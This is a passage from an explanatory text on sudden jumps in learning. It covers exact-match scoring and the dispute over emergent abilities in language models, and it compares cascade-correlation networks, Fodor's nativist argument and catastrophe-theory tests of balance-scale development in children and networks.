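Scoring can have a similar effect on language models. These models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right, a rule called exact match. If an answer has k tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect answer is pᵏ:

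| Probability that each token is right | Loss per token (−ln p) | Exact match, 3 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.343 | 0.028 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.729 | 0.349 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.970 | 0.904 |

A model whose per-token accuracy rises from 50% to 70% has learned a good deal, but its exact-match score on ten-token answers rises by less than three percentage points. Going from 70% to 90% per token adds another 32 points. Small tests make the early progress even harder to see. At 50% per-token accuracy, a model has a 91% chance of getting every question wrong on a test of 100 ten-token questions.

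The curve for p¹⁰ is steep but has no break, while a single pass mark creates one. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a pass/fail score can jump even if the underlying quantity rises in arbitrarily small steps. It also describes exact match over several fields as a common way for benchmarks to create a threshold.

A pass mark has less effect on an average over many questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines the average score as the probability that a model's underlying score exceeds the mark. If some questions are much easier than others, the model passes them at different times, and the average can rise gradually even though each question is scored all or nothing. The average jumps only if the model passes many questions at about the same time.

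### The dispute over emergent abilities

These scoring rules became controversial after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) collected examples of emergent abilities, which only larger models have. The paper noted that researchers had found the loss to follow a predictable curve over more than seven orders of magnitude of scale, but that nobody could predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

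One example was multi-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI described in 2020. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* reports that performance was close to chance from 100 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) up to 13 billion, where it jumped. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* reports that the ability to do three-digit addition and subtraction emerged in the model with 13 billion parameters, and the ability to do four- and five-digit problems only in the one with 175 billion.

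This order is expected under exact-match scoring. A model needs p = 0.79 to get half of its three-token answers right, but p = 0.93 to get half of its ten-token answers right. Success on longer answers therefore seems to appear later even if the model is equally good at every token. But longer sums also involve more carrying, so the order alone does not show that scoring was responsible.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the choice of metric was the better explanation for why abilities seemed to appear suddenly and at unpredictable model sizes. They argued that discontinuous or strongly nonlinear scores could produce both effects even if the models themselves improved smoothly. Quanta Magazine reported that when the three rescored addition problems by how much of the digit sequence was correct, performance improved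 steadily with model size.

They also examined results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and found that most of its metrics never showed emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, questions the score they used to decide this. For example, four models of increasing size might score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The emergence score divides the overall rise, 85 points, by the median step between neighbouring models, 10 points, which gives 8.5. That is below the threshold they used for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

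*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues accept metrics such as exact match, and that their argument is about predictability. If a continuous score rises steadily, researchers can see the improvement coming. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with one wrong digit, so a jump in exact match can be a real jump in usefulness without being a jump in learning.

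In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still summarised the argument by saying that accuracy jumps while the underlying loss and token probabilities follow a smooth, predictable power law. This fairly describes the cases Schaeffer and colleagues explained, but it does not cover later findings with continuous scores.

### Jumps that survive continuous scoring

Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the metric explanation on two sets of multiple-choice exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. They took checkpoints from the middle of training and scored each in three ways. One was ordinary accuracy. Another was the probability the model gave to the correct choice. The last was the Brier score,

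$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left(y_{ij} - \hat{y}_{ij}\right)^2$$

where N is the number of questions, C the number of choices, ŷ the probability the model gives to a choice, and y is 1 for the correct choice and 0 for the others. A model that gives each of four choices a probability of 25% scores 0.75, and lower is better.

All three scores began to improve when the pretraining loss, the model's error at predicting ordinary text, fell below a certain level. Du and colleagues concluded that continuous metrics do not remove the tipping point. They proposed defining an emergent ability by loss instead of size, as an ability that models have at lower pretraining loss but lack at higher loss.

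A defender of the metric explanation could reply that a continuous score can still be strongly nonlinear. For example, when a model chooses between two options, the probability of the correct one is a logistic function of the correct option's raw score minus the other's. If that difference rises from −12 to −6, the probability rises from 0.000006 to 0.0025, which looks flat on a linear scale. The logarithm of the probability would rise steadily.

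This reply works better for open-ended answers than for the exams. In an open-ended answer, the correct word may start out as one of many thousands of candidates, so its probability can be tiny. On the repetition task that Baherwani and colleagues gave to Pythia, a logarithmic scale might reveal progress before the jump. On a four-choice question, a model that knows nothing already gives the right answer a probability of about 25%. The curve is steep there, so the probability would have risen noticeably if the model had begun to favour correct answers. Scoring is therefore an unlikely explanation for the flat stretch that Du and colleagues found.

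The 2025 survey lists other tasks that show discontinuities under continuous metrics, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, though only in comparisons between models of different sizes.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looked for jumps during training instead, using several continuous measures, including word length, changes in vocabulary, and KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The measures changed abruptly at the same time, which the paper presents as evidence of a genuine reorganisation. Scoring is an unlikely explanation because the measures share no pass mark. However, they are not fully independent, since a network that starts to spell words correctly could change its word lengths and its vocabulary together.

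The clearest cases are sudden drops in the training loss itself, as in the grid-filling transformer of Gopalani and colleagues. Their squared error involved no pass mark or discrete answer, and training used this error to adjust the weights. A response rule that the experimenter applies afterwards cannot have caused the drop. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI systems work, reaches a similar conclusion from a wider set of studies. It attributes some reported jumps to metrics, but notes that others appear in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples, and in the network's internal representations.

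A smooth loss curve can still hide abrupt learning, because a language model's loss is an average over an enormous variety of text. If the loss depended equally on 1,000 skills, and the model learned each one abruptly at a different time, no single jump would change the total by more than 0.1%, and the curve would look smooth. Howlett's 100 runs blurred together in the same way. The predictable scaling curves that Wei and colleagues cited are therefore compatible with sudden changes in particular abilities, and researchers have to measure the loss on each task separately to find those changes.

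### The role left for thresholds inside the network

The response rule cannot explain a jump in the loss on a single task, but thresholds in the units still might. They are not necessary for every such jump, because the chains of weights in linear networks produce jumps without them. In nonlinear networks, thresholds can still sharpen or delay a transition.

Transformers have a built-in threshold of this kind. For each token, a mechanism called attention gives the earlier tokens raw scores and converts these into shares that add up to 100%. Suppose there are 1,000 tokens and one relevant token has a score d higher than all the others. Its share is

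$$\frac{e^{d}}{e^{d} + 999}$$

The share is 0.1% when d is 0, 0.7% when d is 2, 10% when d is 4.7 and 90% when d is 9.1. If d rose at a steady rate, the relevant token would have little influence for the first half of the rise and would dominate by the end. The rate is unlikely to be steady, because a token with a tiny share has little effect on the output, so training barely corrects its score. The threshold and the compounding of weights therefore reinforce each other.

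Tasks can contain thresholds too. *From Approximation to Emergence* observes that some abilities of large models can be broken down into memory, knowledge of language, and working out the task from examples in the prompt. If a question requires all three, the chance of success is roughly the product of three probabilities, so the score behaves like exact match even if the answer is a single token. Partial credit for the answer will not reveal early progress, but testing each component separately might. By the book's standard, a claim of emergence is therefore stronger if it survives changes of metric, prompt and question subset, and a check of the mechanism.

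Testing whether thresholds in units cause a jump requires recording the units' inputs as well as their outputs. If the net inputs or attention scores rise steadily from checkpoint to checkpoint while the outputs jump, the activation function has produced the jump. If the net inputs also jump, the cause is in the weights or in earlier units.

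## The case that the network must add units

Steep units and compounding weights can make a fixed network reach a solution suddenly, but only one that its units and connections could already express. In the 1990s several psychologists argued that when children make larger advances, they become able to represent something new. Thomas Shultz and his colleagues at McGill University based models on this idea, using networks that add hidden units as they learn. They mainly trained these networks with cascade-correlation, a method that computer scientists had invented for other purposes.

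### How cascade-correlation works

Fahlman and Lebiere, in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* (1990), wanted to make training faster. In an ordinary network all the hidden units change at once, so the part of the task left for any one of them keeps shifting. Cascade-correlation trains new hidden units separately and then leaves them alone. The network starts with only input and output units and a bias, and every input connects directly to every output. Training then repeats this cycle:

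1. The program trains the weights leading to the output units until the error stops falling noticeably. If the error is low enough, training ends.
2. Otherwise, the program creates a pool of candidate hidden units with random weights. Each candidate receives connections from all the inputs and all the existing hidden units, but sends nothing to the outputs yet. The program freezes the network and trains the candidates' incoming weights, so that their activations vary as closely as possible with the remaining error.
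3. When the candidates stop improving, the program installs the best one, discards the rest, and freezes the new unit's incoming weights for good.
4. The program connects the new unit to every output and goes back to training the output weights.

Installing a unit in this way is called recruitment. The score that decides which candidate wins is

$$S = \sum_o \left|\, \sum_p \left(V_p - \bar{V}\right)\left(E_{p,o} - \bar{E}_o\right) \right|$$

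where V is the candidate's activation on training example p, E is the remaining error at output o, and a bar marks an average over all the examples. The inner sum is a covariance, apart from a constant factor. Its sign doesn't matter, because the weight from the new unit to an output can be positive or negative.

A new unit can help a lot or hardly at all, depending on how strongly its activation correlates with the remaining error. If the output unit is linear and this correlation is r, the best output weight, with a matching change in the bias, removes a fraction r² of the remaining squared error. That is 9% for a correlation of 0.3 and 81% for a correlation of 0.9.

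In cascade-correlation, candidate units learn gradually outside the network, so its performance cannot change while they train. This produces a plateau before every recruitment, whatever the task.

The method did make training faster. In one standard test, a network has to tell apart the points on two interlocking spirals. Cascade-correlation succeeded in all 100 of Fahlman and Lebiere's runs, adding 12 to 19 units and taking 1,700 epochs on average, compared with 8,000 for the best earlier result with a fixed network.

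### The balance scale with recruited units

In *Modeling Cognitive Development on Balance Scale Phenomena*, Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt (1994) applied the method to Siegler's task. Their networks had two outputs and four inputs, which gave the load and distance on each side. The inputs were whole numbers from 1 to 5, so four blocks counted as more than three from the start, which was not true of McClelland's input code.

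Each network began with 100 of the 625 possible problems and received one more in every epoch of output training. Each problem had a 90% chance of having equal distances, a stronger bias than McClelland's. Before each epoch of output training, the program tested the network on 24 problems and assigned it to one of four stages, which correspond to Siegler's four rules.

Of the 16 networks, 11 went through all four stages in order within 300 epochs. Two stopped at stage 3 and one at stage 2. The other two went from stage 2 straight to stage 4, and one of those later fell back. Nine networks added one hidden unit, six added two, and one added three.

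This was an advance on McClelland's network, which never settled into Rule IV and needed separate hidden units for load and distance. Shultz and colleagues did not design any hidden units, although in one network the two recruited units came to specialise in load and distance. But they also changed the input code, the training set and the training method, so the comparison does not show that adding units caused the improvement.

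Reaching stage 4 also does not show that a network compares torques. It could instead add load and distance on each side and choose the side with the larger sum. This requires no hidden units, because each output needs only a weighted sum of the four inputs. Shultz and colleagues tested this addition rule for another purpose and found that, with five pegs and five blocks, it fails only when the torques are equal or nearly equal.

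It gives the right answer to 573 of the 625 problems. On a test made up like theirs, it would score about 21.7 out of 24 on average, and their criterion for stage 4 was 20. So a network could be credited with every stage up to the last without recruiting any units. But this only means that suitable weights exist, and training the output weights alone might not find them.

The order of the stages depended on the training set, as it had in McClelland's work. In pilot runs without the bias towards equal distances, the networks skipped stages 1 and 2. If the training set did not expand, they learned all its problems before getting far through the stages.

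Shultz and colleagues reply that the bias is not the only way to get the right order. The stages also appeared in the right order when they trained networks first on problems in which only the loads differed, and then on an unbiased mixture. They conclude that the order depends on the network concentrating on load early on, whatever the reason. This makes the biased training set less of a special assumption, but it means that recruitment does not explain why load comes before distance.

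### Whether the jumps coincide with recruitment

If new units cause the jumps, a network should advance soon after it recruits one. Shultz and colleagues linked 13 of their 24 recruited units to a quick move to the next stage. (They then mention "the other nine", although 11 remain.) Comparing these 13 units with the sequence of stages in each network gives a less favourable picture:

| Advance | Networks that made it | Advances linked to a new unit |
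|---|---|---|
| To stage 2 | 16 | 1 |
| To stage 3 | 13 | 7 |
| To stage 4 | 13 | 5 |
| Total | 42 | 13 |

More than two thirds of the advances did not come just after the network recruited a unit. The move from stage 1 to stage 2, the main focus of later tests for discontinuity, almost never did. Shultz and colleagues suggest that the remaining units may have helped maintain a stage or prepared the next one more gradually, but they acknowledge that this is hard to verify.

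The 13 matches are not conclusive either, because Shultz and colleagues don't say how soon an advance had to follow or how many matches chance would produce. A stronger test would be to copy a network just before it recruits a unit, then train one copy with the new unit and the other without it, but they did not report doing this.

The transitions were not especially abrupt either. A network often went back and forth between two neighbouring stages before settling into the higher one, and Shultz and colleagues describe the transitions as soft and tentative. They predict that children who take the test repeatedly at short intervals will also alternate between neighbouring stages rather than answer at random. This prediction is useful, but it does not favour networks that add units, because a network with noisy threshold units would also waver near a boundary.

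The error changed more sharply than the stages did. In the two networks whose errors Shultz and colleagues plotted, the sharp breaks in the curves came when the network added a unit. The error usually rose at first, then fell as the output weights adjusted. If the same is true of children, a child who has just acquired a new way of representing a problem should briefly make more mistakes.

Recruitment and improvement match more clearly in a simulation of conservation, Piaget's term for understanding that, for example, spreading out a row of objects does not change how many there are. Shultz describes the simulation in a book chapter, *Developmental Transitions*. The networks received the length and density of two rows before and after a change to one of them, and had to judge which row had more items or whether the rows were equal. They trained on 420 problems and, by the end of training,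 averaged 95% correct on 100 new ones.

In the run that Shultz plots, the proportion of correct answers rises suddenly after the second recruitment. A statistical analysis found a large jump in these networks generally, similar to one that other researchers had found by following children over time. However, Shultz does not report how often the jump came just after a recruitment.

Standard cascade-correlation puts each new unit in its own layer, so every addition makes the network deeper. Shultz (2006), in *Constructive learning in the modeling of psychological development*, used a variant that can place a new unit either in the current top layer or in a new one. In the conservation task, this variant produced the same results with fewer layers and connections, so the earlier results did not depend on the extra depth.

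### Velocity, time and distance

The McGill group trained fixed networks for comparison on another task, in which the learner is given two of velocity, time and distance and has to infer the third. Friedrich Wilkening had found that five-year-olds add velocity and time to judge distance, whereas adults multiply them. To judge time, five-year-olds subtract velocity from distance, while ten-year-olds and adults divide distance by velocity. To judge velocity, five-year-olds go by distance alone, while older participants subtract time from distance.

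*A connectionist model of the development of velocity, time, and distance concepts* (Buckingham and Shultz, 1994) simulates this development with cascade-correlation networks. The networks began with identity rules, such as treating velocity as equal to distance, then moved to rules that add or subtract, and finally to the correct rules, which multiply or divide.

In *Computational Power and Realistic Cognitive Development*, Buckingham and Shultz (1996) then gave the same problems to 720 fixed networks, 180 of each of four designs. They tried three learning rates and three settings of momentum, which carries part of each weight change into the next.

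| Hidden units | Reached division for time and velocity | Showed subtraction for both | Showed every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | most | 13 | 5 |
| 3 | 180 | 4 | 3 |
| 4, in two layers | 172 | 6 | 1 |

Only nine of the 720 networks went through every stage. Networks with one hidden unit could not reach the final stage, and larger ones skipped the middle stages. In *Generative connectionist models of cognitive development*, Shultz, Buckingham and Oshima-Takane (1996) describe such fixed networks as either too weak or too powerful.

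Cascade-correlation networks also have direct connections from inputs to outputs, which the fixed networks lacked. Buckingham and Shultz added these connections to 20 fixed networks with two hidden units. All 20 reached the correct rules, but 14 skipped the subtraction stage, going straight from the identity rules for time and velocity to division. So the direct connections alone do not explain the growing networks' success.

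The test was strict in some ways. Buckingham and Shultz checked the networks every five epochs and counted a rule as a stage only if it fitted best at four checks in a row, so a fixed network that subtracted for less than 15 epochs was counted as skipping that stage. The full sequence also included an identity rule for time and division for velocity, neither of which Wilkening had found in people. A fairer test would have left these out, but most fixed networks would still have failed it, because it would have kept subtraction, which children clearly use.

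A more serious gap is that the experiments varied the learning rate and momentum but not the size of the starting weights. In the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues analysed, small starting weights cause learning to happen in stages. Fixed networks with much smaller starting weights might have stayed longer at the intermediate rules.

Even if the result holds for all fixed networks, it does not support the claim that jumps need new units. The larger fixed networks went from a crude rule to the correct one without stopping at an intermediate stage, which is a bigger jump than any the growing networks made. In this task, adding units explains the intermediate stages better than it explains sudden progress.

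### Fodor's argument

Another argument for adding units concerns what any learner can acquire. In a debate between the followers of Piaget and those of the linguist Noam Chomsky, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued against Piaget's constructivism, the view that children build more powerful ways of thinking out of weaker ones.

Fodor argued in 1980 that learning a concept means forming a hypothesis and testing it against evidence. To learn the concept "red square", a child has to test whether the things in question are red and square. But a child who can frame that hypothesis can already represent red, square and their combination. So the child can learn from experience which hypothesis is true, but experience cannot give the child the ability to express a new one.

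Japola-DesVergnes (2013), in *No more Mad-dog Concept Nativism*, explains that a learner can build complex concepts from simpler ones but has nothing from which to build the simplest. On Fodor's view at the time, the simplest concepts therefore had to be innate.

An early reply to Fodor, *On the impossibility of acquiring more powerful structures* (1986), objected that he had left out changes in the learner's structure. More powerful structures might emerge through self-organisation, without the learner combining concepts it already had. The paper illustrated this with a simple neural network.

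Steven Quartz applied the argument to fixed networks in 1993. The arrangement of units and connections in such a network limits the functions it can compute, and training only selects among them. If a fixed network learns something, its structure must have allowed a solution, or a good approximation to one, from the beginning. In this respect a fixed network is the kind of learner Fodor described.

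Cascade-correlation seems to escape this limit. Before it recruits its first unit, a network cannot compute exclusive-or ("one or the other but not both") under any setting of its weights, but with one more unit it can. Mareschal and Shultz (1996), in *Generative connectionist networks and constructivist cognitive development*, conclude that networks of this kind escape Fodor's criticism. Several of these writers also appeal to biology. Quartz and Sejnowski (1997), in *The neural basis of cognitive development*, describe brain growth as a progressive increase in what the brain can represent. However, much of this growth consists of new connections between nerve cells, so it is better evidence for growing networks in general than for recruiting whole units.

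One objection is that a large enough fixed network could represent the solution from the start. *Developmental Transitions* answers that oversized networks tend to memorise their training examples and do badly on new ones, and that evolution could not have prepared a network of the right size for every skill a person might need. The first argument now looks weak, because language models such as GPT-3 are very large fixed networks and can handle a great deal of text that was not in their training data.

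A large fixed network does not refute Fodor, because it already contains the possible solutions, as his argument requires. But the objection does separate the claim that a learner can come to represent something it could not represent before from the claim that sudden progress depends on this. The plateau in the linear network with two weights counts against the second claim, because that network could represent the solution from the start and still reached it late.

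Whether growth answers Fodor is also debatable. If the learner is the whole program, including the pool of candidate units and the procedure that installs them, then it could build the larger network from the start, and its range never expands. A supporter of growth could reply that the program never states "exclusive-or" as a hypothesis before learning it, because it only adjusts weights to match an error. But the same is true of gradient descent in a fixed network, so this reply removes much of the contrast between growing and fixed networks.

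The psychologist Gary Marcus rejected the broader idea that neural networks can rescue constructivism. In *Can connectionism save constructivism?* (1998), he examined the models in *Rethinking Innateness* and argued that they relied on representations their designers had built in. In his simulations, the models also failed to derive abstract representations of their own and did not generalise as people do.

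According to *Developmental Transitions*, the simulations in that book used fixed networks, so Marcus's results do not directly concern networks that add units. But part of his criticism applies to those networks too. Shultz's balance-scale networks received load and distance as separate numbers, and adding hidden units does not explain where a child gets these quantities.

Raijmakers and Molenaar (2004) report two further objections to the claim that hidden units acquire new concepts. One is that such representations would still have to combine freely, as "red" and "square" do. The other is that networks may learn only associations that depend on the context of their training examples, not concepts. Recruitment alone does not resolve either objection. It selects a unit because its activation varies with the error in one task, which does not make the unit available for others.

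### Learning and development

Shultz uses recruitment to distinguish learning from development. Sirois and Shultz (1999), in *Learning, Development, and Nativism*, define learning as change within an existing structure and development as change of the structure itself. In a network, learning means adjusting weights and development means adding hidden units. Learning can therefore happen without development, but development always involves learning, because the candidate units must learn before recruitment and the output weights must adjust afterwards.

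*Developmental Transitions* maps Piaget's terms onto the same scheme. Processing an input without changing any weights corresponds to assimilation, in which the child fits new information into existing ways of thinking. Training the output weights corresponds to accommodation, in which the child changes those ways of thinking to fit the information. Recruiting a new unit corresponds to reflective abstraction, in which the child reorganises thought at a higher level.

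Without a distinction between learning and development, anything that learns in stages could count as a model of development. Sirois and Shultz argue that a network with a fixed structure implements only learning, even if its performance jumps and matches the data from children. They say that a network that adds units has genuine discontinuities in its learning because its structure changes.

If development is defined as recruiting new units, a fixed network cannot develop, but this definition doesn't explain what causes a jump in behaviour. A network that recruits a unit and removes 1% of its error has developed, while a fixed network that suddenly masters a task has only learned. To help decide whether a child has learned or developed, Shultz suggests checking whether a model that fits the child's progress has recruited units. This check is informative only if no fixed network fits the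 data equally well.

In *Developmental Transitions*, Shultz still considers fixed networks suitable for abilities that infants develop in every culture, because evolution could have produced the right structure in advance. His examples include vision, hearing, memory, categorisation and parts of language. Other researchers had already used fixed networks to model how infants sort things into categories and how they come to understand that hidden objects still exist. Shultz would use growing networks for skills such as mathematics or computer programming, for which evolution could not have produced a structure in advance.

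This division concerns which skills evolution could have anticipated, not which ones children acquire suddenly. Shultz and his colleagues had conceded more about sudden acquisition in 1994, when they accepted that small, continuous weight changes in a fixed network can produce large qualitative changes in behaviour. They concluded from their own networks that some transitions happen when a unit is recruited and others through weight changes alone.

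## Does a fixed network pass the tests for a true discontinuity?

Sirois and Shultz called learning truly discontinuous only when the network's structure changes, which excludes fixed networks by definition. Psychologists at the University of Amsterdam proposed tests from catastrophe theory that use only behaviour, so researchers can give the same tests to children and networks. The psychologists applied these tests to the step from Rule I to Rule II on the balance scale.

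### The cusp model

Catastrophe theory deals with systems that settle into a stable state and can lose it as conditions change. In its most popular form, the cusp model, a behaviour Z depends on two control variables, X and Y, both of which change smoothly. We can picture the system as a ball on a curved track whose height at position Z is

$$V(Z) = \tfrac{1}{4}Z^4 - \tfrac{1}{2}YZ^2 - XZ$$

The ball can rest only where the track is level, which means that

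$$Z^3 - YZ - X = 0$$

If Y is −3, this equation has one solution for every X. The track has a single valley, and the ball's position shifts smoothly as X changes. If Y is 3, the track has two valleys whenever X is between −2 and 2, with a hill between them. Suppose the ball is in the left valley and X slowly rises from −2 to 2. The ball creeps from Z = −2 to Z = −1. Then the left valley disappears and the ball rolls across to Z = 2. If X falls again, the ball stays on the right until X is back at −2.

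The mathematician Christopher Zeeman illustrated the model with a dog that is both angry and afraid. Roughly, X is the dog's rage minus its fear, and Y is their combined strength. The dog's behaviour changes gradually when both emotions are weak, but when both are strong it will either attack or flee, and can switch abruptly between the two.

Van der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise Cognitive Development*, argued that a real transition between Piaget's stages should show the same signs as any other system with two stable states. They took their list from the physicist Robert Gilmore, who called the signs catastrophe flags. Five of them occur while both states exist:

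| Sign | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bimodality | Scores form two peaks | 560 children aged four to eight took a conservation test, and their scores clustered at the low and high ends |
| Inaccessibility | Few scores fall between the peaks, because the middle state is unstable | A very angry and very frightened dog does not stay indifferent |
| Sudden jump | A small change in a control variable causes a large change in behaviour | A frightened dog grows steadily angrier and abruptly attacks |
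| Hysteresis | The switch back happens at a different point | The dog keeps attacking after its anger has dropped below the level that set it off |
| Divergence | A tiny initial difference leads to opposite behaviour | Rage and fear rise together in a calm dog, and a slight lead for one of them decides between attack and flight |

Two peaks in the test scores are, on their own, weak evidence of a discontinuity. If children improve quickly but continuously, few will score in the middle on the day of the test, so the scores will still form two peaks. This is why van der Maas and Molenaar wanted to see several signs together.

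Hysteresis is the most telling sign of a true discontinuity, but it is hard to test because the experimenter has to move a control variable in both directions. This rules out a child's age, but not the thickness of a piece of clay. In 1980 Preece considered children who think that rolling a ball of clay into a sausage changes its weight. As the clay is rolled, such a child may first call it heavier because it is long, and later lighter because it is thin. Preece expected hysteresis here, with the child switching back at a different thickness when the experimenter reversed the process.

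But a system with two stable states does not always show hysteresis. If the ball always moved to the deeper valley, a rule catastrophe theorists call the Maxwell convention, it would switch at X = 0 in both directions.

By these standards, compounding weights can produce a jump without producing a discontinuity. Van der Maas and Molenaar conclude that a growth model by the psychologist van Geert, based on the Verhulst equation for growth with limited resources, produces accelerations but no catastrophes without an additional term. The linear network with two weights follows the same kind of equation, du/dt = 2u(s − u). For every positive target strength s, its output has only one stable value, s itself, so a smooth change in s moves that value smoothly. The long plateau occurs because the network approaches this value slowly.

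### Early tests of McClelland's network

Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, repeated McClelland's balance-scale simulations and applied tests based on catastrophe theory. They found no evidence of stage transitions. Since similar analyses of children had found such evidence, they concluded that networks of this type could not reproduce the children's results.

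They also tested whether such networks learn concepts or only associations. Raijmakers and Molenaar (1996) describe the method in *An Experimental Test of Rule-like Network Performance*. The learner sees pairs of figures that differ in shape and colour, and learns that, say, the round one is always correct. The experimenter then changes the rule without warning, either by reversing it, so that the triangle becomes correct, or by changing the dimension, so that colour matters instead of shape.

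A learner that has memorised each pair separately should find the change of dimension easier than the reversal, because the old answer is still correct for one of the two pairs. A learner that has learned that shape matters should find the reversal easier. Animals learn the change of dimension faster, while people over six learn the reversal faster. Most of the networks behaved like the animals. One design learned both equally fast, but a trial-by-trial analysis showed that it resembled four-year-olds.

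This is a reasonable objection to treating the networks as models of older children, but it has little bearing on discontinuity, because a learner could acquire associations suddenly or concepts gradually.

Jansen and van der Maas also compared children with McClelland's network in *Statistical test of the rule assessment methodology by latent class analysis* (1997). Latent class analysis sorts people into a small number of groups, each with its own probability of answering each item correctly. Latent class models fitted the answers of 484 pupils in grades 7 and 8, but not the data from the network.

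Schapiro and McClelland object that the method assumes distinct groups from the start. They also show that its results depend on how the analyst defines those groups. In a later set of data from children, the analysts defined the groups separately for each of two tests, and the share of Rule II users seemed to fall from 39% to 32% between them, although scores had improved. When Schapiro and McClelland applied the first test's definitions to both, the share rose from 39% to 50%.

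### The hysteresis test with children

Jansen and van der Maas then tested for the signs directly in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II* (2001). They gave 314 children aged six to ten a set of balance-scale problems on paper, with no feedback. In a second experiment, they gave 302 children an adapted version.

*Rule transition on the balance scale task* (Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, 2007) describes nine problems that tested for hysteresis, each with equal numbers of blocks on the two sides. The blocks on the left stayed on the first peg. Those on the right started on the second peg, moved outwards one peg from one problem to the next until they reached the sixth, and then moved back the same way. The difference in distance rose from one to five and fell to one again. Jansen and van der Maas assumed that a larger difference makes distance easier to notice, so it served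 as the control variable.

A child who follows Rule I answers "balance" every time and gets all nine problems wrong. A child who follows Rule II gets them all right. Children who change during the test can show other patterns, as in these examples, where 1 is a correct answer and 0 a wrong one:

| Difference in distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
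| Hysteresis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden jump | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maxwell pattern | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A child who is moderately sensitive to distance would produce the Maxwell pattern by noticing large differences and missing small ones, so the pattern is not a sign of discontinuity.

Seven of the 314 children (2.2%) showed hysteresis, 26 (8.3%) showed a sudden jump and 11 (3.5%) showed the Maxwell pattern. About 64% kept to Rule I or Rule II throughout. Another 16% gave answers that fitted none of these patterns, a larger share than the three groups that showed change combined.

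In a control test, the distances stayed the same and only the shade of the blocks changed, from black to white and back. No child showed hysteresis or the Maxwell pattern, which suggests that the seven cases were not just careless answering. But nine children (2.9%) showed a sudden jump, so some children started to use distance merely because they saw one distance problem after another.

Scores on a short test beforehand also formed two peaks. Schapiro and McClelland report that 52% of the children had the score expected under Rule I and 24% the score expected under Rule II, with only 13% in between. Divergence was the only sign that did not appear. Jansen and van der Maas had expected the two peaks to be more distinct for problems with five blocks on each side than for those with one, but found no significant difference. They concluded that four of the five signs strongly supported a discontinuous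 transition.

The evidence for hysteresis is thin, since it comes from seven children in the first experiment. Three switched back only one step away from where they had first switched, three switched back two steps away, and one three steps away. The two peaks and the gap between them are much clearer, but a rapid continuous change could also produce them.

### Why the original network failed

Schapiro and McClelland gave McClelland's original network nearly the same test. They trained ten networks, tested each after every epoch from 5 to 60, and treated each of the 560 sessions as one child. These networks had only five pegs, so the difference in distance went up to four and the hysteresis test had seven problems.

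The scores had two peaks, with a partial gap between them. There were no sudden jumps or hysteresis, but 91 sessions (16.3%) showed the Maxwell pattern.

This result was inevitable because the weights did not change during a session and the network had no noise, so it always gave the same answer to the same problem. If it answered "balance" to a difference of two when the difference was increasing, it had to give that answer again when the difference was decreasing. No network tested in this way could show hysteresis or a sudden jump, whether it had learned gradually, abruptly or by adding units.

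The same point follows from the mathematics of the cusp. In *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development* (1995), van der Maas and Molenaar contrast the cusp with regression formulas, which give exactly one output for each setting of their variables. The cusp equation can have two stable solutions for the same setting, and the system's history determines which one occurs. McClelland's network passes activation only from input to output, so with its weights frozen, it gives one output for each input, as a regression formula does, regardless of what inputs came before.

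### Adding noise and an adjustable gain

To let the network change during a session, Schapiro and McClelland made two additions. They added a little random noise to the units' net inputs, and they let the network adjust its gain, the constant that sets how steeply a unit responds. The two hidden units for load shared one gain and the two for distance shared another. Both gains began each session at 1. After every problem, the program changed them as follows:

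$$g_{\text{new}} = g_{\text{old}} + \gamma \sum_i \delta_i \,\text{net}_i$$

The sum covers the hidden units that share the gain, and net is a unit's net input. The learning rate for the gain, γ, was 1. δ indicates in which direction, and how strongly, a change in the unit's net input would reduce the error.

The test gave no feedback, so Schapiro and McClelland treated the network's own answer as correct. Suppose the two outputs are 0.83 and 0.21. The response rule turns them into "left side down", which corresponds to outputs of 1 and 0, and the program adjusts the gains to bring the outputs closer to those values. On a distance problem, this tends to strengthen the influence of distance. If the answer is "balance", the target is 0.5 for both outputs, which tends to weaken that influence. Each answer therefore makes a similar answer more likely on the next problem, which gives the network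 a short-term history.

They tested 30 such networks after each of the same 56 epochs:

| Pattern | Children (314) | Original network (560 sessions) | Network with noise and adjustable gain (1,680 sessions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 7 (2.2%) | 0 | 34 (2.0%) |
| Sudden jump | 26 (8.3%) | 0 | 87 (5.2%) |
| Maxwell pattern | 11 (3.5%) | 91 (16.3%) | 92 (5.5%) |

The extended network thus showed hysteresis about as often as the children did. Its scores also had two peaks, and like the children, it showed no divergence.

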